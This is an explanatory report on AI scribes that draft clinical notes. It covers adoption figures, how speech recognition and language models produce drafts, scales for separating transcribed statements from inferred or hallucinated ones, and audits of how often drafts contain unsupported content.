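# Marking which statements in AI-drafted clinical notes are inferred rather than transcribed

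## How does an AI scribe write a note, and what can each statement rest on?

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note, which a clinician then reviews and signs. The note is the written account of the visit in the patient's medical record. Other clinicians use it to treat the patient, insurers use it to decide what to pay, and lawyers read it when something has gone wrong. Researchers and vendors also call AI scribes ambient scribes, digital scribes or, in Britain, ambient voice technology. Related tools summarise the patient's existing chart rather than a conversation.

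Many statements in AI-drafted notes repeat or reword what somebody said during the visit. Some are unspoken conclusions that the language model drew from the conversation or the chart, and a few have no source at all. They are usually all written in the same style, so the clinician reviewing the draft cannot tell from the wording which statements need checking.

Older documentation software hardly raised the problem of telling inferred statements from transcribed ones, because with dictation the doctor composed every sentence and the machine typed it. Leung, Coristine and Benis, in *AI Scribes in Health Care* (2025), borrow a scheme in which documentation moves from human-led work with dictation and templates, through a mixed stage where AI turns conversations into summaries, to computer-led systems that ask a human only about exceptions. They judged that health care had moved firmly into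 the mixed stage within about three years. At this stage, a person is responsible for sentences that the AI composed.

### How many clinicians use one

Published figures on AI scribe use vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest electronic record system. In June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. These hospitals count as adopters even if only a few of their doctors have ever opened the tool.

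The share is much lower among individual clinicians. Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five American academic institutions, and 21% had adopted a scribe, according to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026). Only 32% of those adopters used the scribe in more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, which covers the same study. That is about 7% of all the clinicians studied. The American Medical Association (AMA) asked about a broader category in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The share who used it to summarise charts rose faster, from 12% to 28%.

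Surveys disagree about how many British general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one in September and October 2025, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* gives 14% of 1,003 GPs for August 2025. A month cannot explain a gap of that size. The two teams recruited through different online companies, and Derksen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample had too many young and male GPs, though reweighting it by sex and role only moved the estimate to 43%. Australian figures also differ. Howden (2026), in *AI tools for doctors*, cites a November 2025 poll by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners that put use at around 40%, while The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* reports 18.7% of 1,535 GPs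 and suggests that respondents may disagree about what "use" means.

Between a seventh and two-fifths of the doctors in these surveys used a scribe at least sometimes, and fewer relied on one for most visits. Most of the counts date from 2025 or early 2026, so use at the end of 2026 is probably higher.

### From the recording to the signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider health care, divides the process into five steps: a microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript with the speakers separated, a language model drafts the note, the clinician reviews the draft, and the text goes into the record. Each step can change what a statement in the note rests on.

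A phone is usually enough for the recording. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, physicians at a university health system ran a scribe made by Abridge from Epic's mobile app on an iPhone or iPad.

Speech recognition then maps the sound to words. Its standard measure is the word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

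Professional human transcribers have a word error rate of about 6%. O'Kane and colleagues found one study of dental speech, which tested ten systems on narrated orthodontic records. The best commercial product scored 5.4%, and an experimental system that added a language model scored 3.7%. These averages are good, but they count a lost "not" the same as a lost "um", and at 5% the transcript of a 2,000-word visit contains about 100 errors. One system in the dental study changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Error rates rise with background noise and several speakers, and they were higher for non-native English speakers and for Black patients than for white patients.

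Software must also work out who spoke (diarisation). AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells HealthScribe, a service on which other companies build scribes. According to its manual, HealthScribe produces a transcript that labels every turn as clinician or patient and time-stamps every word. If several clinicians or several patients take part, the software numbers them. The labels matter because the meaning of a phrase can depend on the speaker. "No chest pain" is a finding if the patient says it, but may be part of a question if the doctor does. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often garbled or dropped "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be the patient's entire answer. When that happens, the transcript keeps the doctor's question but loses the reply, and anything the draft contains about the answer is a guess.

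Most of the difficulty in tracing a note's statements to their sources begins at the drafting step. The drafting is done by a large language model, a neural network that has learned from large quantities of text to predict the next word from the words before it. It receives the transcript, often a template with headings, and in some products parts of the patient's chart, and it writes the note word by word. A transcript is correct if it matches what people said, but drafting, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, requires judgment about what is clinically relevant, how to organise it and what the note can safely leave out. These choices vary between products. When several scribes processed the same encounter, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent between them.

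The model uses the same process whether it is restating the patient's words or adding a diagnosis, and the text alone doesn't show which it did. Developers who want to record the difference have to add a way to do so. HealthScribe, for example, links each sentence of its summary to passages in the transcript.

In one comparison of products, AI scribes took about a minute to draft a note for a 15-minute visit. Reviewing a draft takes longer. Clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each one. Rob Hosking, a GP who chairs the Australian college's technology committee, told newsGP in *GPs AI scribe use doubles in one year* that doctors must check every time because scribes make errors, but that in a hurry "the temptation is to just hit import". A clinician who signs the note adopts all of it as their own, including the inferences.

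Most products in the comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite relied on copy-and-paste to get the note into the record. In Derksen and colleagues' survey, only 55% of current users had a scribe integrated with their computer system. Copy-and-paste generally transfers only the text, without links back to the transcript.

### What the four parts of a note tell the reader

Clinicians commonly write notes in four parts whose initials spell SOAP. *Subjective* contains what the patient reported, such as a cough, when it started and how bad it is. *Objective* contains what the clinician observed or measured through an examination, laboratory tests or imaging. *Assessment* contains the clinician's conclusion, usually a diagnosis or a short list of possible ones. *Plan* contains what will happen next, such as a prescription, a test or a return visit.

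The format organizes the note and is also an old, coarse way to mark sources. "Fever for two days" under Subjective means that the patient reported it. "38.9 °C" under Objective means that somebody measured the temperature. A diagnosis under Assessment is the professional opinion of the person who signed the note.

AI scribes keep the headings but assign sentences to them differently. According to AWS, HealthScribe sorts each turn of the conversation by its content into Subjective, Objective, a joint category for Assessment and Plan, or a remaining category for small talk and transitions. The summary has finer sections, some of which the manual defines by topic. The "history of present illness", for instance, covers severity, onset, timing and current treatments. A sentence about onset therefore belongs there whether the date came from the patient, the chart or the model's inference, but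 the heading still suggests to a reader that the patient gave it.

Objective findings are a more basic problem because a scribe that works from sound cannot see a rash or feel a swollen gland. In KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, the Pennsylvania physician Dina Capalongo says she now has to announce her findings during the examination. With her stethoscope on a patient's neck, she may say that she hears no bruit, a murmur that can point to diseased arteries. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgery professor in Minnesota, prefers to stay silent during uncomfortable examinations because such commentary may frighten the patient, and she records the findings afterwards. Either way, the observation reaches the note only through the clinician's words. If the clinician neither speaks nor types, the draft should have nothing under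 Objective, and any statement that does appear there came from a source other than the clinician's account of the examination.

### Seven possible bases

Consider an invented visit. A woman tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for three weeks. The doctor asks whether anything else has changed, and she mentions only "the new blood pressure tablet". The doctor listens to her chest, remarks that it sounds clear, and suggests a different tablet and another look in a month. Her chart lists lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, 10 mg daily, started five weeks earlier. The scribe has access to the chart, and its draft includes these lines:

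> The patient has had a dry cough for three weeks. She started lisinopril 10 mg daily five weeks ago. The cough is a side effect of lisinopril.

The sentences share a tone and a level of confidence, but their sources differ. The patient said how long she had had the cough. The drug's name, dose and starting date come from the chart, since she gave none of them. Nobody said that the drug caused the cough. The model inferred this, reasonably, because lisinopril belongs to a class of drugs well known for causing a dry cough and the doctor wanted to change the tablet. But the doctor may have meant the switch as a test, while still considering a lingering infection. If the causal claim stays in the signed note, a later prescriber may avoid the whole class of drugs because of a conclusion that no clinician stated.

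The same visit can illustrate every basis that a statement in a draft might have.

| Basis | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's words | Dry cough for three weeks | The recording or transcript |
| The clinician's words | Chest clear | The recording or transcript |
| The chart | Lisinopril 10 mg daily, started five weeks ago | The medication list |
| The clinician's later input | Throat slightly red, typed in after the visit | The clinician's own memory |
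| A template default | Heart sounds normal, a stock phrase in the examination section | The template, which has no tie to this visit |
| The model's inference | The cough is a side effect of lisinopril | The facts it started from, and whether they suffice |
| Nothing | Referral to a lung specialist | No passage to find |

A statement can have a good basis and still be false. The recording can confirm that the patient said three weeks, but she may have miscounted. It can also prove that the doctor called the chest clear, but the doctor may have been wrong.

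Many record systems let a clinician insert a complete normal examination with one click and then change whatever was abnormal, a feature that predates AI scribes. A phrase like "heart sounds normal" can therefore remain in a note even when nobody listened to the patient's heart. An AI scribe that fills in such a template can also include normal findings that nobody checked, and these are hard to tell from findings the clinician spoke aloud.

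It can also be hard to tell from a note whether a statement was inferred or invented. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, calls hallucinations "quite rare" there. KFF Health News gives a typical example, in which a note includes a planned referral to a neurologist, or a follow-up in two weeks, that the doctor may never have mentioned. If the patient had described numbness in one hand, the referral would be an inference from her symptoms, but a poor one, because a plan is a decision and the doctor had not made it. Without such a complaint, the referral would have no basis. Some clinicians do want the model to infer. Of 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used their scribe, 20 mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or finding possible diagnoses.

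### How clinicians mark sources by hand

Clinicians had ways to show the basis of a statement long before software drafted their notes. They write "patient reports" or "patient states" to attribute a claim to the patient, and "denies" to record a negative answer to a question. They use quotation marks when the exact words matter. "Per chart", "per daughter" or "per outside records" names another source, and "on exam" marks a direct observation. For their own conclusions, they write "likely", "suspect" or "possible", or put a question mark before the diagnosis.

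A careful doctor might have written up the cough like this: "Reports dry cough for three weeks. Lisinopril 10 mg daily started five weeks ago per chart. Cough possibly due to lisinopril; will switch and reassess." With these few added words, a reader new to the case can tell which part to check with the patient, which with the pharmacy and which with the doctor.

Clinicians use these marks out of habit, and busy ones use them unevenly. The marks are informative because a person who writes "per chart" has normally just looked at the chart. A language model that has learned from medical prose can produce the same phrases by imitating its style. It can write "Patient denies chest pain" because notes of this kind usually include that phrase, even if nobody asked about chest pain during the visit. The word "denies" then wrongly implies that the patient was asked and said no.

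## Where does transcription end and inference begin?

The wording of a draft doesn't show which statements the model inferred, so a person or a program has to compare the draft with its source. Sorting statements into supported and unsupported doesn't separate the inferred ones from the transcribed ones. In the cough example, "dry cough for three weeks" and "the cough is a side effect of lisinopril" could both pass as supported, even though the patient stated how long she had coughed and the model inferred the cause.

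Three groups have published finer scales. Abridge and Augnito, which both sell clinical documentation software, built theirs to find errors in notes. Microsoft researchers proposed one to show readers of any AI-written text how each claim relates to its source.

### Three scales

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* sets out the company's internal guidelines, under which every factual claim in a note gets one of five levels of support:

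- *Directly supported*: the claim matches the transcript, with no meaningful deviation or assumption.
- *Reasonable inference*: nobody said it, but other interpretations are highly unlikely, and most clinicians would confidently conclude the same from the transcript alone.
- *Questionable inference*: the claim is plausible, but so are other interpretations, and most clinicians would not feel confident.
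- *Unmentioned*: nothing in the transcript states or implies it.
- *Contradiction*: it conflicts with something in the transcript.

A separate scale grades the harm an unsupported claim could do if nobody corrected it. Severity is minimal if most clinicians would expect little or no effect on care, moderate if some harm is plausible but substantial harm unlikely, and major if the claim would probably damage care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. A claim's ratings on the two scales can differ. For example, a slightly wrong dose may be close to what the doctor said and still be dangerous, partly because it is hard to notice.

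In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) from Augnito's research group sort statements into five tiers. Tier 1 is direct statements. Tier 2 covers paraphrase, such as "postprandial pain" for pain after every meal, and the replacement of a drug's brand name with its generic name. Tier 3 is inference, such as "likely" peptic ulcer disease in a patient with burning upper abdominal pain who takes antacids. Tier 4 is information with no basis in the conversation, and Tier 5 is contradiction. They count the first three tiers as supported and the last two as hallucinated. They illustrate Tier 4 with a note that records a family history of diabetes after the patient reported no family history, but by their own definition this example belongs in Tier 5 because the note contradicts the patient.

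*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes distinguishing the ways a source can support a claim, including quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on an extra assumption. If the source is "The cat sat on the mat", a reader can deduce that the cat is able to sit. To conclude that an animal sat on the mat, the reader also needs to assume that a cat is an animal. This is a workshop proposal, and the researchers have not yet turned it into a finished scale or tested it on readers.

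| Relation to the conversation | Abridge | Vachhani and colleagues | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what somebody said | Directly supported | Tier 1, supported | Quotation |
| Rewords it faithfully | Directly supported | Tier 2, supported | Paraphrase |
| Nobody said it, but it follows with little doubt | Reasonable inference | Tier 3, supported | Deduction, induction or an extra assumption |
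| Nobody said it, and other readings are as plausible | Questionable inference | No tier of its own | Induction or an extra assumption |
| Has no basis | Unmentioned | Tier 4, hallucinated | Outside the proposal |
| Conflicts with what somebody said | Contradiction | Tier 5, hallucinated | Outside the proposal |

The two companies differ most in the fourth row. Abridge has a level for plausible guesses, whereas Vachhani and colleagues have to put them in either Tier 3, where they count as supported, or Tier 4, where they count as fabrications.

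Both companies' scales also measure support against the conversation, so facts from the chart don't fit them well. In the cough example, the medication list confirms that the patient started lisinopril five weeks earlier, but she never said so. By Abridge's definitions, that sentence would probably be "unmentioned", the same level as a made-up fact. A provenance label therefore has to show the source of the support as well as its strength.

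Sarkar and colleagues point out that almost any inference has some unstated premise, so their last category, "support that needs an extra assumption", could include everything in the others. For clinical notes, it helps to ask what kind of premise is missing. Some premises are definitions that anyone can look up, such as that Zestril is a brand of lisinopril. Others are facts about the patient, such as how many cigarettes he smoked a day, or medical judgments, such as which disease best explains his symptoms. A statement can reasonably count as transcribed if it follows from the conversation with only a definition added, because a reader with a medical dictionary can confirm it. If it needs anything more, it is an inference.

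### Why "inferred" and "wrong" are separate questions

Sometimes a statement in the draft matches one passage of the transcript, but a later passage shows that it is false. Abridge gives the example of a patient who says he has been taking Prozac for about two years, then corrects himself and says it was Lexapro. If the draft lists Prozac, a reviewer who checks only the first passage will find it confirmed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found the same kind of mistake in notes from two commercial scribes. A clinician had proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, but the notes recorded the splint as applied.

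Clinicians' own notes also contain claims that the transcript doesn't support. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, split therapists' notes from 45 rehabilitation sessions into 862 claims. Five language models judged whether the transcript entailed each claim, meaning that the claim had to be true if the transcript was. By majority vote, 475 claims were not entailed. Those claims could still be correct, because the therapists had watched their patients walk, measured distances and felt how much help each person needed, but had said little of it aloud. An AI scribe that wrote the same sentences from the audio would have been guessing, even if the sentences were correct.

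Researchers disagree about whether a correct inference should count as an error. Vachhani and colleagues argue that it should not, because doctors also interpret what patients say, and if developers penalise a model for doing so, its notes may be faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. Accepting reasonable inferences cut the hallucination rate they measured from 35% to 9%, so the choice matters to vendors. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, starts from the opposite principle, that a good note stays strictly within the evidence of the dialogue and that plausible additions put patients at risk.

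That dispute is about how to score a note, and it doesn't have to be settled before statements are labelled for the reviewing clinician. Even if Vachhani and colleagues are right that a well-founded diagnosis deserves the verdict "supported", the clinician still has to treat it differently from a quotation. She can check a quotation by listening to the recording, but to check an inferred diagnosis she has to weigh the facts behind it and decide whether she agrees. As Sarkar and colleagues point out, a reader who sees the word "supported" may never ask how the statement is supported. In *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, Roth and Ayers (2026) want the record to show which content the software transcribed, which it inferred and from what. They add that better data won't remove the need for this, because a more plausible inference is still an inference and may be harder to question.

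### One sample note, statement by statement

Vachhani and colleagues print a complete transcript alongside the note a language model wrote from it. A man has had burning pain in his upper abdomen for three weeks. He takes ibuprofen almost every day for his knee, and not always with food. The doctor examines him, orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and starts him on a drug that protects the stomach lining.

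The table lists eleven statements from the note. The last column gives the verdicts Vachhani and colleagues published. The labels in the third column are this report's own. They are based on the distinction above between definitions and other premises, and they use Abridge's levels to grade inferences and unsupported statements.

| Statement in the note | What the visit contained | Label | Published verdict |
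|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | He said it once gave him a rash | Transcribed | Supported, Tier 1 |
| Epigastric (upper abdominal) tenderness | The doctor said so during the examination | Transcribed | Supported, Tier 1 |
| Denies dysphagia (trouble swallowing) | The doctor asked, and he said swallowing was fine | Transcribed | Supported, Tier 2 |
| Takes lisinopril | He named Zestril, a brand of the same drug | Transcribed | Supported, Tier 2 |
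| Pain frequently wakes him | He said it "sometimes" did | Unsupported (contradiction) | None listed |
| 54 years old | Nobody gave an age | Unsupported (unmentioned) | None listed |
| 15 pack-year smoking history | He smoked for about fifteen years, amount unknown | Inferred, questionable | None listed |
| Alert, in no acute distress | Nobody described how he looked or gave vital signs | Unsupported (unmentioned) | Supported, Tier 3 |
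| Peptic ulcer disease | The doctor named no diagnosis | Inferred, questionable | Supported, Tier 3 |
| Non-penicillin treatment if the *H. pylori* test is positive | He has the allergy, and the doctor ordered the test | Inferred, reasonable | Supported, Tier 3 |
| Consider referral to a gastroenterologist | The doctor planned only a return visit | Inferred, questionable | Supported, Tier 3 |

Vachhani and colleagues also list two fabrications for this visit, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamide drugs, but neither appears in the note they print. The errors in that note are smaller and look like paraphrase. It changes "sometimes" to "frequently", wine on "most evenings" to wine every night, and the doctor's decision to stop ibuprofen "for now" to an order to stop it immediately. Software that labels a statement as transcribed whenever it finds a passage on the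 same topic would give all three that label.

The model may well have made up the age. Vachhani and colleagues describe the task as writing a note from a transcript, and this transcript contains no age. Fox and colleagues saw commercial scribes make up names and sexes when the recording left them unclear. The age could also have come from the patient's chart, which the doctor refers to twice, if the scribe had access to it.

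The smoking history looks like a unit conversion:

pack-years = packs smoked per day × years smoked

Fifteen years of smoking gives 15 pack-years only at one pack a day. At half a pack it gives 7.5, and at two packs 30. The number of packs a day is a fact about the patient, so it can't be looked up in a dictionary. It can also affect his care. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended yearly lung cancer scans for people aged 50 to 80 with at least 20 pack-years who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. This man quit ten years ago. If he is 54 and smoked a pack and a half a day, he has 22.5 pack-years and qualifies, but a doctor who relies on the note's 15 pack-years will think he doesn't.

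"In no acute distress" is a stock phrase for a patient who looks comfortable. Vachhani and colleagues accept it as a standard summary for someone with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs, and the man calls his pain "pretty bad". A more generous reader might call the phrase a questionable inference, since the man answers every question calmly. Either way, the doctor was in the room and can quickly confirm it if something draws her attention to it.

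Vachhani and colleagues give "likely" peptic ulcer disease as their example of Tier 3. The doctor's tests and treatment make a suspected ulcer a reasonable inference. But the sample note omits "likely" and lists peptic ulcer disease before any test results are available, although irritation from ibuprofen or acid reflux could cause similar pain. The same evidence gives weaker support to this stronger claim. A label therefore has to apply to the whole statement, including how certain it sounds.

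Vachhani and colleagues count the referral as "supported" because guidelines recommend a specialist if treatment fails. That makes it good advice, but the doctor never decided on it, so they are using the word broadly. The sentence in the note also proposes an upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach. Under their safety floor, any test or procedure that nobody mentioned must count as hallucinated, but the version of the claim they list as supported omits the endoscopy. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat an order for a diabetes blood test as a legitimate inference from a patient's symptoms, which the same rule would seem to forbid.

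### Lay words and clinical terms

Much of a scribe's job is turning everyday speech into medical language, which usually adds no new information. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, did this by hand when they edited Abridge drafts. They compared 71,173 draft sections with the final versions and found 7,576 places where a lay term had disappeared and the clinical equivalent listed in a dictionary had appeared. These were spread over about 6% of the sections.

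Some pairs in their dictionary are safer to exchange than others. "High blood pressure" and "hypertension" are interchangeable if the patient meant a diagnosis, but if she meant one high reading at the pharmacy, "hypertension" adds a diagnosis she didn't report. Replacing "flu shot" with "vaccine" is accurate but loses which vaccine it was. In one section, "brittle bones" became "osteoporosis". That is usually what people mean, but osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare genetic disorder, is also called brittle bone disease. Clinicians who knew their patients made these edits, whereas an AI scribe making the same ones may have only the phrase to work from.

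A clinical term contains an inference, however small, if it could be false while the patient's words are true. The sample note places the man's pain "retrosternally", behind the breastbone, but he had said only that the burning went up into his chest. Vachhani and colleagues call this an anatomical translation. Strictly, it narrows the location, though few doctors would want a warning about it. Labelling every such inference would make the important ones harder to notice, so a usable system needs a threshold. Abridge's severity scale is one possible basis for it.

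Vachhani and colleagues instruct their AI judge to accept a "terminology upgrade", but Roth and Ayers describe a case in which an upgrade does harm. A psychiatrist may deliberately write "cluster B traits", a term for a group of personality disorders, because the patient is still coming to terms with a diagnosis or because the clinical picture may change. A draft that says "borderline personality disorder" sounds more precise and reads like an ordinary note, but it names one disorder from the group. The psychiatrist can restore the vaguer term if she notices the change, but the transcript contains no reminder of her choice because she never explained it aloud.

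### Diabetes from metformin and HbA1c

Abridge's main example of a reasonable inference is a visit in which doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, and monitoring HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past few months. Nobody says "diabetes", but the note mentions it. This middle category has a precedent in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), two of whose co-authors worked at Abridge. The researchers coined the term "circumstantial inference" for conclusions that a conversation suggests without stating. In everyday dialogues, these made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and another large model of 2023, compared with 1% for an older, smaller model. The researchers warned that inferring diabetes from talk about blood sugar has more serious consequences than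 inferring that two speakers are married.

Abridge defines an inference as reasonable only if other interpretations are highly unlikely. Whether inferring diabetes from metformin meets that standard depends on the patient. According to *Patient-specific effects of metformin on the hepatic metabolism in adolescents*, doctors also prescribe the drug for prediabetes (raised blood sugar below the diabetic range) and polycystic ovary syndrome (a hormonal disorder). Prediabetes is harder to rule out because doctors monitor blood sugar in those patients too. But few of them take the drug. Among 59,232 American clinic patients in *Metformin Prescription Orders among Patients with Prediabetes in a National Network*, 3.0% received a prescription within a year of diagnosis and 6.1% within five years.

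Diabetes is therefore likely for a man of sixty, but less likely for some other patients. *Metformin exposure in first trimester of pregnancy* covers 168 cases in which women took the drug early in pregnancy. Only 86 of the women (51%) had diabetes of any kind, including gestational diabetes, and some of the others took metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome or infertility. Although this is an unusual group and the figure doesn't take the HbA1c test into account, it shows that the same words in a transcript can justify a reasonable inference for one patient and a questionable one for another.

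The label "inferred from metformin and HbA1c monitoring" is correct for both patients, and the clinician can settle the question from the chart. Grading the inference is harder. Abridge's levels depend on what "most clinicians" would conclude, and the company concedes that clinicians may disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were real. Their agreement scored 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The five AI models that Hossain and colleagues used as judges also disagreed often. They were unanimous on only 381 of the 862 claims (44%), even though they only had to decide whether the transcript supported each claim, not how well. Some of these models were small, and stronger ones might agree more often. For now, a label that names the basis of an inference is more reliable than one that rates its quality.

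### "Denies" and "does not endorse"

In the sample note, "denies dysphagia" implies that the doctor asked about trouble swallowing and the patient reported none. If the doctor had not asked, the statement would be unsupported, even if the patient could swallow normally.

Roth and Ayers show how much wording can matter in psychiatry. Unlike "patient denies suicidal ideation", "patient does not endorse suicidal ideation" leaves open whether anybody asked. The second phrase records that the clinician considered the risk, and a psychiatrist may choose it deliberately, for instance after assessing safety in another way. A scribe that changes "does not endorse" to "denies" therefore reports a conversation that may never have taken place.

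The cautious wording, that the patient "did not endorse" suicide, is no safer when the model chooses it. The phrase is literally true if nobody mentions suicide during a visit, but in a note it implies that the clinician considered the risk, and only the clinician knows whether she did.

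## How often do AI-drafted notes say things the conversation does not support?

When researchers counted whole notes, they found at least one hallucination in roughly a tenth to a third of AI drafts. Other published error rates range from about 1.5% to 70%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers measured errors rather than from the scribes. Some teams counted sentences and others whole notes, several included omissions, and each team decided for itself which inferences were acceptable and which were errors.

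### The main audits

The lowest rate for whole notes comes from doctors who judged drafts of their own visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried a scribe in July and August 2024 and rated some of its notes. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of 356 drafts, and in 9.3% they found information that someone had mentioned but that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Some drafts may have had both faults, so between 11.5% and 20.8% contained an unsupported statement of either kind.

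A statement was a hallucination in that study only if it was both inaccurate and never discussed, so correct inferences did not qualify. The physicians had been at the visits and could recognise false statements, but they rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours later, and may have missed some.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the scribe vendor Suki, gives a higher rate. Suki's scribe wrote a note from each of 97 recordings of real visits, and a specialist who had never met the patient wrote another from the same recording. Two clinicians then reviewed both notes without knowing who or what had written them, and answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucination. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes.

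In two audits of simulated visits, most errors were omissions. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned 11 real visits into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents found errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions, 19 were irrelevant or misplaced text, and 20 were additions or wrong outputs. At most 20 drafts, therefore, contained an addition or wrong output.

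Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five products and graded the notes against a list of key elements for each case. According to Fox and colleagues, Anderson's team found errors in 26.3% of the elements, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. Grading against a list is a good way to find omissions, but it may miss invented details that are not on the list.

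Fox and colleagues also cite the largest sentence-by-sentence study. In it, 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and marked 1.47% of the sentences as hallucinated. Like Palm and colleagues' study, this one has ties to a vendor.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared the most products. According to HealthDay, eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from recordings of five primary care cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. The AI notes scored lower in every case, but a quality score doesn't show how many notes contained a false statement. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, rated the notes of all six scribes they tested as good to excellent, although none was consistently free of errors.

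| Audit | Material | Who judged | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes by three products on 142 simulated consultations | AI models; clinicians checked samples | Notes with a verified failure, including omissions | 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits | The physician who saw the patient | Notes with a hallucination | 11.5% |
| Palm and colleagues | One AI note and one physician's note for each of 97 real visits | Two blinded clinicians per note | Notes with a hallucination | 31% of AI notes, 20% of physicians' |
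| 50-doctor annotation | 12,999 sentences written by language models | Doctors | Hallucinated sentences | 1.47% |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 notes by two products on 11 scripted visits | Medical residents | Notes with any error, including omissions | 70% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Notes by five products on 14 simulated visits | Graders with a list of key elements | Note elements with an error, including omissions | 26.3% |
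| Reddy and colleagues | Notes by eleven products and 18 people on five recorded cases | 30 blinded raters | Quality score out of 50 | AI lower in all five cases |

Three of the rates in the table are similar, but mostly by coincidence. Palm and colleagues' 31% covers only hallucinations, whereas Fox and colleagues' 31.3% and Taylor and colleagues' 32% also include omissions. Fox and colleagues found failures in 177 notes, of which 87 (15.4% of all their notes) had omissions. The other 90 (16% of all their notes) must have had failures of other kinds, and some of the 87 probably did too. The share of their notes with a failure other than an omission therefore lies between 16% and 31.3%.

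The 1.47% looks far lower than everything else, but it counts sentences, and a note has many of them. If errors fell on sentences at random, the share of notes affected would be:

share of notes affected = 1 − (1 − share of sentences affected)^(sentences per note)

If 1.47% of sentences contain an error and errors occur independently, about 31% of 25-sentence notes will contain at least one. In practice errors cluster. More than two-thirds of the notes in Fox and colleagues' audit had no verified failure, while one had 18 findings. Clustering would push the share of affected notes below 31%, but the example shows that a vendor counting sentences could truthfully advertise a 1.5% error rate for a product while another team counting notes reports errors in nearly one in three. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published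 hallucination rates.

### How Fox and colleagues counted

The audit by Fox and colleagues (August 2026) is the most recent of these and describes its method in the most detail. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, though they did not use its products in the study. The audit had five steps.

1. They assembled 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American visits. The team wrote the other 40 itself, and planted details in 30 of them that scribes tend to mishandle.
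2. Three commercial scribes, which the paper does not name, wrote 565 notes. Two of them listened to replayed audio. The third received the transcripts and wrote two notes for each, using different templates. None had access to a patient's chart.
3. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, eleven times looking for one particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
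4. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these candidates separately, with the full note and transcript. Their instruction was to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so at all. Both rejected 4,663 candidates, and both upheld 423.
5. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 cases on which they had split, and upheld 195.

This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes. Several of the twelve searches could turn up the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

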